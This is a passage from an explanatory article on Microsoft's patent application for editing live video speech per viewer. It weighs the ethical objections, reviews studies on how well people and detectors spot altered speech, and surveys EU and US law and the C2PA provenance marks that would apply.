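Microsoft had no plan to build the chatbot even though it had won the patent and much of the technology existed. The live-video idea has not got as far. Its application is still pending, with rejected claims, and is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft intends to sell software that rewrites live speech. But one case is not enough to show how often Microsoft's patents lead to products, and this one is probably unrepresentative, because strange patents make headlines more often than patents on minor features that later appear in Word. O'Brien was also describing the company's plans in January 2021, not promising that it would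 never build the chatbot.

According to Hackread, O'Brien pointed out that Microsoft had filed the chatbot application before it introduced its current AI ethics reviews. That explanation does not apply to the live-video application, which Microsoft filed in April 2025, more than four years after O'Brien's remark. Either the reviews did not cover this application or somebody considered the idea and let it go ahead, and Microsoft could say which happened.

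A company's product decisions are better evidence of its plans than a patent application. Microsoft already offers spoken interpretation in Teams meetings, so adding matching lip movements would extend an existing product. The coverage doesn't mention a similar Microsoft product for replacing a speaker's slang, insults or facts.

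## The objections to editing live speech for each viewer

Critics in the press argue that the edits would deceive viewers, leave the public without a shared record of a speech, wrong the speaker, and help fraudsters and propagandists. None of these objections depends on whether Microsoft gets its patent, and all apply to some edits much more than others.

### Deceiving the viewer

The objection that edited speech deceives listeners is older than generative AI. After Microsoft received its censorship patent in 2008, Barney (2008) wrote in *Microsoft To Censor on the Fly* that free-speech advocates objected more to replacing swear words than to censoring them, because listeners might think the speaker had said the new words.

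Applied to the new application, the argument has four premises:

1. The system makes its edits hard to notice.
2. It doesn't tell viewers about them.
3. Viewers can't spot them unaided.
4. People who watch a live speech believe the speaker said what they saw and heard.

If all four hold, viewers will credit speakers with words they never said.

Microsoft practically concedes that the edits would be hard to notice, since its application calls for smooth transitions around every replacement. It is common sense that people tend to believe what they see and hear a speaker say, and this is much of the reason they trust live television.

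The filing supports the premise that viewers would not be told about the edits, but only by omission. Microsoft's summary on Justia describes editing the recording and presenting it to the user, and mentions no label, sound or list of changes. TechSpot found nothing about notice in claim 1, and no press account reports a notice elsewhere in the application. The premise is therefore true of the system as Microsoft summarises it. But a patent application explains how an invention works, and Microsoft could add a label to a product without changing the filing, so nobody can yet say whether a product would notify viewers.

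### How well people spot altered speech

*Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?* (2025), which is about videos of people mixing Arabic and English, includes the closest test of Microsoft's kind of edit. The researchers showed 19 people, 15 of them native Arabic speakers, a sample of 20 videos that each contained one manipulation or none. The participants were right 60% of the time, while guessing would have averaged 50%. When the altered word was an English word in a mixed sentence, 85% of them missed it. The researchers attributed this to better voice cloning in English and to the natural change of tone when a speaker switches languages.

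Participants did far worse at locating the edit, scoring 0.79 out of 100 on a measure that required a fairly close match to the altered moment. The redrawn lips rarely helped them detect it, as they based only 8.7% of their "fake" verdicts on the picture.

Edits are also hard to detect from sound alone. In *Detecting the Undetectable* (2025), 17 listeners each rated 60 clips from 1 (sure that someone had edited part of it) to 5 (natural and unaltered). A third of the clips were real, a third had a cut-and-paste edit, and a third had new speech that AI had generated to fit the words around it. Listeners found the AI edits harder to notice than the cut-and-paste ones. Microsoft's transitions would also serve to fit new speech to the words around it.

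Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, got a much more encouraging result. They tested 80 people in person, 31 of them hearing and 49 deaf, hard of hearing or users of cochlear implants. Accuracy was between 84% and 87% on clips with audiovisual manipulation. But in one comparison, the less accurate group called 29.7% of the authentic clips manipulated, so a population of alert viewers would also mistake a lot of authentic footage for manipulated footage.

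Most other research is fairly pessimistic about people's ability to spot deepfakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites a study of political deepfakes in which people did only slightly better than chance, even with warnings or incentives. According to earlier work reviewed in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people also overestimate their own ability and rely on visual clues that reveal little. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that training people to listen for clues such as pauses and audible breaths helps modestly.

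The researchers asked people to judge whether clips were fake, which may have made edits easier to spot than they would be for someone watching a council meeting with no reason to suspect them. But the *Habibi* videos came from a ready-made collection, and a system with only a few seconds to work would probably produce less realistic lip movements, making its edits easier to notice. The evidence supports the claim that people often miss a good one-word edit, but not that they always do. That is enough for the deception argument, because missing one important edit can mislead a viewer.

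Detection software has a similar weakness. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) tests a detector on more than 100,000 recordings in which AI had changed one word. When the rest of the recording was untouched, the detector caught 31.0% of the edits from one program and 36.6% from another. It caught 2.4% when the altered part made up less than a tenth of the clip and 92.8% when it was at least half.

The same detector caught every edit when the editing program re-encoded the whole recording, which left traces throughout. A system that processed an entire stream might therefore be much easier to detect than one that changed only the marked words.

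### When the viewer chose the settings

The best reply to the deception argument is that viewers who turn on the edits know about them. If someone asks for a speech in Portuguese and a German minister appears to speak it, nobody has deceived them.

This works for translation because the viewer knows that all the words have changed, but it works less well for occasional edits. Suppose a viewer has asked the system to replace idioms with plain words, and a minister appears to say, "We have to accept that this will hurt." Because the viewer doesn't know when the system has made an edit, they can't tell whether the minister was that blunt or actually said "bite the bullet".

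The reply gets weaker when someone other than the viewer chooses the edits, as a publisher would for a finished recording. Parents who have swear words removed for a 12-year-old are fairly easy to defend, since parents already decide what their children watch. But an employer that streamed a staff meeting and replaced "layoffs" with "changes" would be deceiving its staff, even if it had chosen the settings carefully.

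A viewer's choice also applies only to that viewer. If they record 20 seconds of the edited stream and post it, everyone who watches the clip sees the edited version without having chosen it. The survey of AI-generated voices cites research in which people judged video deepfakes more accurate than crudely edited "cheap fakes" and were more likely to share the deepfakes.

### Losing the shared record

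People can argue about a speech, or hold the speaker to it, only if they can establish what the speaker said. If Microsoft's system gave two viewers different words and neither could tell that anything had changed, they might end up arguing about two different speeches. For example, two people watching a mayor speak live could disagree about whether the mayor got the cost of a bridge right because each heard a different figure.

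The same confusion would help speakers disown things they did say. A minister caught making a cruel remark could suggest that the viewer's phone had changed the sentence. That excuse sounds absurd today, but it would be more believable if millions of phones had the feature.

However, audiences already get different versions of a speech, and public debate continues. Subtitlers drop words so that people have time to read, dubbing writers change lines to fit the actors' lips, and two interpreters at the same summit will choose different verbs.

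Viewers can see or hear when someone has translated a speaker's words. Subtitles usually leave the original voice audible, an interpreter has a different voice from the speaker, and a dubbed actor's lips don't quite match the words. A careful person who hears something shocking through an interpreter checks the original before condemning the speaker. Microsoft's system would copy the speaker's voice and match the lip movements to the new words, removing the signs that prompt people to check.

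A label could restore some of that caution. A permanent "edited by AI" notice would be the easiest to add but probably the least useful, because it wouldn't identify the changed words and viewers would soon stop noticing it. A better label would highlight each replacement in the captions and show the original word when the viewer taps it.

Designers may resist such visible disclosure. Partnership on AI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse* describes a similar conflict at Respeecher, a voice-cloning company. Its greatest obstacle was finding a way to tell audiences about a synthetic voice without spoiling an immersive experience. A film can put this information in its credits, but a live speech has no credits, and viewers may act on the words before it ends.

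A visible label helps, but mainly with the objection that the editing deceives viewers. Even with perfect labels, two viewers would still have heard different words. To settle what the speaker said, they would also need an original that both could play, and storing one as "ground truth" on a company's server wouldn't give them access to it.

### Changing people's words without asking them

One objection is that an edit could wrong the speaker even if it fooled no one and every viewer liked it, because people have a legitimate interest in the words others hear from them. Microsoft's summary includes no step in which the speaker agrees to the changes or finds out about them. The targets Dupré reports also include stutters and "y'all" alongside mistakes.

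Some companies already build the speaker's agreement into their products. Atlassian's *Speech Editing at Loom* describes a feature of the video-messaging tool Loom that lets people record one message and then swap in different names or company names, in a clone of their own voice. Each recipient hears different words, as in Microsoft's proposal, but the speaker chooses them. Respeecher also obtains consent before it clones a voice.

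Defenders of the system can reply that it would help viewers understand speakers. Someone learning English may not know the idiom "bite the bullet", and most people can't follow a speech in Hungarian. Redrawn lips might help a deaf viewer lip-read a translation. Speakers generally want people to understand them, and subtitlers aren't expected to get a politician's permission before translating a speech.

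This defence is much stronger for translation than for the other edits. A caption could explain an idiom without changing the speaker's voice. "Y'all" hardly needs explaining, and it is more precise than the standard "you" because it refers to more than one person. Replacing it with "you" would make the sentence slightly less clear and the speaker less recognisably Southern.

Stuttering is a harder case because not everyone who stutters wants it edited out, and many have spent years learning to stop hiding it. Stamma, a British charity for people who stammer (the usual British word for stuttering), has campaigned for broadcasters to put more of them on air, under the slogan "No Diversity Without Disfluency". If a speaker decided to stutter openly on television, Microsoft's system could still remove the stutter for some viewers.

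Other people who stutter might welcome software that makes them sound fluent, such as the system that *STEAMROLLER* describes, for a job interview or a difficult phone call. Listeners may also find a speaker with long blocks easier to follow after editing. These are good reasons to give the tool to the speaker, but weaker reasons to give it to the audience, because viewers would benefit while the speaker could no longer choose whether to be edited.

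Accent-changing software has already caused a dispute of this kind. GreyB's *Real-Time Accent Conversion Model* describes a patent on using machine learning to convert speech from one accent to another. The start-up Sanas makes software that changes call-centre workers' accents during calls. In 2022, critics accused it of making the workers sound like white Americans. Sanas said the software reduced bias and misunderstanding.

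The software may well reduce the abuse that a worker in Manila gets, but it still makes the customer's prejudice the worker's problem to fix. The worker at least knows that the software is running and may benefit from it. A lecturer whose "mispronounced" words change only on a student's tablet neither knows about the change nor benefits from it.

### Fraud and propaganda

The simplest objection is that the system would make fraud and propaganda easier, because it would let dishonest people change what a real person says live and hide the change.

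The obvious reply to fears of criminal misuse is that criminals can already alter live video. Scammers swap faces on live calls, and researchers have published fast methods for redrawing lips. Microsoft's patent won't deter criminals, and they don't need a licence to it. This reply is close to decisive for the scam in which someone impersonates a company's finance director on a video call, because the scammer controls the camera and has no use for a viewer profile.

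A live system that edits speech for each viewer would add a different problem by placing false words in a real event. Suppose a central banker announces an interest rate of 4.5% and some viewers hear 5.4%. They could confirm that the banker really is speaking in that room at that moment, and only the number would be false. With a delay of a few seconds, they might place a trade before they saw a correction.

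Tailoring would also make the lie harder to expose. Fact-checkers usually start with a clip that many people have seen. If only 200 people heard the false rate and everyone else heard the correct one, the victims would seem to have misheard.

The attacker would have to control the stream or the viewer's device to do this, though. An ordinary scammer would need to lure people to a copied stream or a malicious app. A government that controls the country's main video platform already has that access. The system would therefore probably aid propaganda more than fraud.

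The speaker's consent answers the previous objection but would make the problem worse in political campaigns. A candidate could agree to a version of a rally in which rural viewers hear "I will cut the fuel tax" and city viewers hear "I will keep the fuel tax". Politicians have always told different audiences different things, but a reporter could go to both meetings and compare what was said. With edited video, both audiences would be watching the same rally, so a reporter could not find the difference by attending.

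### From cutting "um" to removing "not"

The table shows how far each argument applies to five edits, assuming that the system hides the edit, gives no notice and hasn't asked the speaker. The exception is the muted word, which leaves an obvious gap.

| Edit | Deception | Shared record | Wrong to the speaker | Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting "um" | Only if the hesitation matters | No | Slight, but serious for a stutter | Hardly |
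| Muting a swear word | No | Hardly | Slight | Only if the list grows beyond swearing |
| Translating an ambiguous threat | Yes, about the ambiguity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting a politician's wrong figure | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if it flatters them | Yes |
| Removing "not" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The speaker's objection arises first, when the system removes hesitations and stutters. Most people would be glad to have an "um" removed, and some would pay for it, but treating a stutter as the same kind of clutter implies a judgement about how people should talk. Deception is a minor worry at this stage, except when the hesitation is evidence, as when a minister hesitates after being asked about a payment.

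Replacing a swear word is more deceptive than muting it, because viewers can notice a silence but not a convincing substitute such as "darn". The harm is usually tiny, but it is greater when the swearing is part of the news, as when a politician loses their temper.

Translation begins to weaken the shared record of what a speaker said. In 1956, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western ambassadors something that the interpreter translated as "We will bury you." It sounded like a threat of war, though Khrushchev may have meant that communism would outlive capitalism. People could blame the interpreter for the wording, but with the system Microsoft describes, viewers would see and hear Khrushchev say it in English.

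A viewer who had asked for a translation would know that the words weren't Khrushchev's own, but not that the Russian had two readings. If one viewer heard "We will bury you" and another heard "We will outlast you", they could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the danger of war. A propagandist could also misuse the technology by choosing the harsher reading every time and defending each choice as accurate.

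Correcting a figure looks more helpful than any of these. *SPARC* (2025) describes a research system, designed for live broadcasts, that detects and corrects speech errors in near real time. A language model produces a reference script, and a voice-cloning model then generates the corrected speech. That makes sense for a narrator who misreads a line, since what they meant to say is in the script.

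A mayor who says "forty million" may have meant it and been wrong, so a silent correction would hide a real mistake. The mayor's consent wouldn't fix this, because voters need to know about the mistake.

None of the replies justifies removing the word "not." If a treasurer says, "I did not take the money," and the system cuts "not," the viewer hears, "I did take the money." No viewer would knowingly choose a setting that did this, and the cut doesn't make the speech easier to understand. It could also happen by accident, if the speech recogniser mistook "not" for a stumble.

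The edit would be unusually hard to detect. According to *Unifying Speech Editing Detection and Content Localization via Prior-Enhanced Audio LLMs* (2026), modern speech editors can delete words and leave few traces, so detectors increasingly have to check whether what remains makes sense. Deleting "not" from "I did not take the money" leaves a sentence that makes sense and contains no artificial word for a detector to find.

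## What the law would require of such edits

A patent doesn't give permission to use an invention, so Microsoft would have to follow the same laws on AI-altered video as everyone else. European Union law would require hidden marks in most of the edited video and often a visible label too. The United States has no such general rule, and its state laws cover only parts of the problem.

### Marks and labels in the European Union

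The EU's AI Act sets different duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. *Article 50*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a system that generates synthetic audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial or altered. A deployer that uses a system to make a deepfake must tell the people who see it that it is artificial or altered.

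If Microsoft sold the system to a streaming service, Microsoft would have to build in the marks and the service would have to show the label. A company that built and ran the system would have to do both. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the rules potentially cover narrow tools such as voice cloning, so a firm that supplied only that part might also have to mark its output. A broadcaster that only relayed someone else's edited stream would have neither duty, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

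The EU's rules would still apply to a company based elsewhere if it expected people in the EU to watch. An American streaming service with an account holder in Lisbon would find it hard to argue that it did not expect a viewer in Portugal.

Both duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks, but that grace period would not have covered a new product. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3% is several billion dollars. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

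The Commission's guidelines are the best available indication of how regulators would treat edits like Microsoft's, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

### Cutting an "um" and correcting a figure

A provider does not have to mark output when the AI only assists with standard editing, or when it does not substantially alter the material or its meaning. The European Commission gives noise reduction, minor changes to playback speed and automatic transition clips as examples. It lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the changes that need a mark.

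Cutting an "um" and smoothing the join therefore probably needs no mark. Whether it needs a visible label is slightly harder to say. The Commission says that a radio broadcast is not a deepfake if AI adjusts the volume and noise without altering the words or the speakers' "way of speaking". Removing every "um" does alter a person's way of speaking, so a company could not rely on that example and would have to argue that the edits were cosmetic. That argument is persuasive for a chemistry lecture, but not when the edit removes a minister's hesitation before denying a payment.

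The marking requirement has an exception for people with disabilities who use AI to communicate, for example through a customised synthetic voice. A speaker who smoothed their own stutter could probably rely on it. The exception would be less likely to cover a viewer's app that removed someone else's stutter, because the speaker isn't the one using the technology.

Changing the mayor's "forty million" to "sixty million" would require both the mark and, if a deployer is responsible, the label. It wouldn't help the company much that sixty million is the correct figure, because the legal definition of a deepfake covers content that falsely appears "authentic or truthful", and the mayor never said "sixty million". A lack of intent to deceive wouldn't help much either, because the Commission says the deployer's intentions don't matter.

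Translation falls between these cases. A translation spoken in the minister's own voice would need a mark, although AI translations of text do not. It may also need a visible label, depending partly on what the audience expects. A viewer who has just selected Portuguese expects a translation, but a bilingual viewer whose profile omits English might not realise that the system had translated an English speech.

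Deployers can't hide the label in a menu or the terms of use. If viewers are likely to join late, a notice at the start is not enough. Under a voluntary EU code of practice, live video should repeat the label at intervals, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). The standard label is an icon with the letters "AI", and the word "modified" is optional.

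The law allows a less intrusive label for evidently artistic work, such as a concert, but not for a council meeting. A news channel would need a label even if an editor approved each change, because the exception for editorial review covers only text.

None of this would tell viewers what the speaker said. The label has to disclose that AI altered the video, but not which words it changed, so the viewer in Lisbon could receive a lawful label and not know that the mayor said forty. Providers also don't have to keep a full history of the content, so Article 50 would not oblige Microsoft to store its "ground truth" recording.

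### When the viewer's own device makes the edit

The AI Act does not require people who use AI for purely personal purposes to label deepfakes. The European Commission applies this exemption even to individuals who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. A viewer who installed an editing app, chose the settings and later shared a clip would therefore not break Article 50, though other laws could apply.

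The app's maker would still be a provider and would have to mark the output in machine-readable form. People can't see such a mark, so friends who watched the clip would learn of the edit only if they ran the clip through a detection tool or their platform labelled it. The code of practice encourages providers to offer an optional button that adds a visible label, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). If the app switched this on by default, viewers would usually be able to see that the clip had been edited.

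A streaming service may still be responsible for the edits if the software runs on the phone. A deployer is whoever decides what the system is for and how to use it, even without technical control. If the service put the feature in its app, wrote the rules and turned them on, it would probably be the deployer even though each phone did its own editing. An employer that edited a staff meeting on company laptops would also be a deployer.

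Real-time content that people consume immediately and nobody records, as in a video game, may also be exempt from marking, but only if marking is not technically feasible and viewers know that the content is AI-generated. To claim this exemption for a phone that edits a stream and saves nothing, the company would have to show that it couldn't add a mark. A screen recording would also undermine the claim that nobody keeps the result.

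### Viewer profiles and the speaker's data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would govern the viewer profile. Age, location and languages are ordinary personal data, which a company can use if it has a legal basis such as consent or the need to provide a service the customer asked for. Religion and ethnicity are in a protected category, so if the profile included them, as some second-hand reports suggest, the company would normally need the viewer's explicit consent.

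It would also need a reason to collect each item, because the GDPR forbids companies to collect personal data they don't need. Cutting an "um" or correcting the price of a bridge doesn't require knowing a viewer's religion. That information would at least be useful for replacing words that offend members of a particular faith.

Leaving out the sensitive fields may not fully solve the problem. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can fall into a protected category if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. Native language does not prove ethnicity, but a system that used it to guess which ethnic insults would offend someone would be treating it as proof.

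The GDPR lets each country set the age, from 13 to 16, at which children can consent to online services by themselves. The 12-year-old in Lisbon would need a parent's authorisation if the service relied on consent. If the profile never left a phone that the family controlled, the app's maker might hold no data about the child.

The speaker also has rights under the GDPR. According to the European Commission, a deployer that makes a deepfake of an identifiable living person needs a legal basis for using that person's data and must follow the GDPR's rules on informing them. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which could be a problem for a system that attributes new words to a mayor. National exemptions for journalism could protect a news organisation, but the provider of a general-purpose video app would find them harder to claim.

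France goes further. DLA Piper reports that the French criminal code punishes people who distribute AI-made or AI-altered content that uses an identifiable person's image or words without their consent, unless the use of AI is obvious or disclosed. This law could plausibly apply if a French service streamed the mayor's corrected figure without a label.

### The patchwork in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on deepfakes. Its main statute on the subject, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, deals with intimate images. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give people rights over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. It had not passed by the start of 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

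California's AI Transparency Act is the closest American equivalent to the EU's marking rule. It requires makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the systems create, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment set the start date at August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50, and requires large online platforms to preserve and display such information from January 2027.

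The California law exempts services that provide only television, films or streaming content not made by users. A broadcaster's own streaming app might therefore be exempt, but a popular editing app probably would not be.

States also have laws on elections and on people's voices. The table applies the main examples to the two edits.

| Law | Status | Cutting an "um" | Changing "forty" to "sixty" |
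| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California AI Transparency Act | Start date of August 2, 2026 | Unclear, since the edit creates little new content | Hidden disclosure, if the system is large enough and not exempt |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, on voice and likeness | In force since July 2024 | Unlikely to apply | Possible if the system clones the voice without permission, with exceptions for news |
| Texas law on election deepfakes | In force since September 2019 | Unlikely to apply | Only within 30 days of an election, and with intent to deceive and to affect the result or hurt a candidate |
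| California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes (AB 2839) | Struck down by a federal judge in August 2025 | None | None |
| NO FAKES Act | A bill when 2026 began | Unlikely to apply | Possible if the edit materially alters the fundamental character of the appearance |

More than two dozen states have some law on election deepfakes, but the California ruling shows that such laws can be struck down. The judge found that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also struck down a companion law that required platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with federal protection for websites that host other people's content. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them.

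Older law may matter more to an American speaker. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court considered a journalist accused of inventing quotations. It held that deliberately changing a person's words does not amount to knowing falsehood in defamation law unless the change materially alters the meaning, which cutting an "um" will rarely do.

Changing the mayor's figure alters the meaning, but it makes the mayor look better informed, and defamation requires damage to a reputation. The mayor would have a much better case if the system had replaced a correct figure with a wrong one. As a public official, the mayor would also have to prove that the company knew the quotation was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

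The Family Movie Act of 2005, a copyright law, lets households use software to skip or mute short parts of a film at home, but its exemption does not cover adding sound or pictures in place of the original. Muting "damn" would fit that model, but replacing it with "darn" and redrawing the speaker's lips would not. Congress wrote the exemption for films, so whether it applies to live streams is uncertain. An edit outside the exemption is not automatically illegal.

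### How hidden marks would work on a live stream

A provenance record, one of the two main kinds of hidden mark, is information attached to a file about where the content came from and what software did to it. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that sets technical standards.

To make such a record, the software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash in the record, along with entries such as "AI edited this video", and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A viewer's software can recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the video since the signing. A valid signature shows who vouches for the record, but not whether the mayor's figure is right.

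Provenance records are easy to lose. For example, a screen recording copies the picture and sound but not the attached record. A watermark is harder to remove because it is made of tiny changes to the picture or sound, which people don't notice but a detector can find. But it holds much less information than a record, and heavy compression or cropping can damage it.

According to DLA Piper, the code of practice requires both for most content because no single technique is reliable enough. The requirements are lighter for altered captions. The law firm Freshfields reports that text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark.

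A live stream has no finished file to hash, but streaming services already cut video into segments of a few seconds, and the system could sign each one. It would have to complete each segment before signing it, which could add a second or two of delay. The watermark would add less delay because the system could insert it while generating the new frames.

Personalised editing complicates signing. If a city signed its original stream and a viewer's phone then changed "forty" to "sixty", the city's signature would no longer match. The app would need to sign a new record of its edit with a key stored on the phone, which a determined owner might extract. But anyone with the city's signed original could use it to prove what the mayor said.

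Short edits are also a challenge for watermarks, because a single replaced word gives the detector perhaps half a second of altered speech. Marking the whole stream would be more robust, but it would show only that the video had passed through the system, not whether it had been changed. The code's signatories have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detection work across different companies' systems.

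### What Microsoft has committed to

Microsoft founded C2PA in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic, and so helped design a suitable labeling tool. Membership does not oblige a company to label everything it makes. In July 2024 Microsoft urged Congress to require AI providers to label synthetic content with provenance technology.

Microsoft's most specific commitment is to the EU code. The European Commission's list of signatories, updated on November 18, 2026, includes Microsoft under the section for providers, which covers marking and detection. Signatories agree to add marks, preserve existing ones where they can, and let people check content for them, normally free of charge. Launching a live speech editor in Europe without marking the replaced speech would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

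Microsoft is not on the list of signatories for deployers, which covers visible labels. This does not mean the company intends to hide edits, since signing is voluntary and the legal duty applies either way. According to the European Commission, a company that hasn't signed must show regulators that its own methods are adequate. If Microsoft ran the system itself and replaced the mayor's "forty", it would still have to tell the viewer in Lisbon that AI had altered the video.
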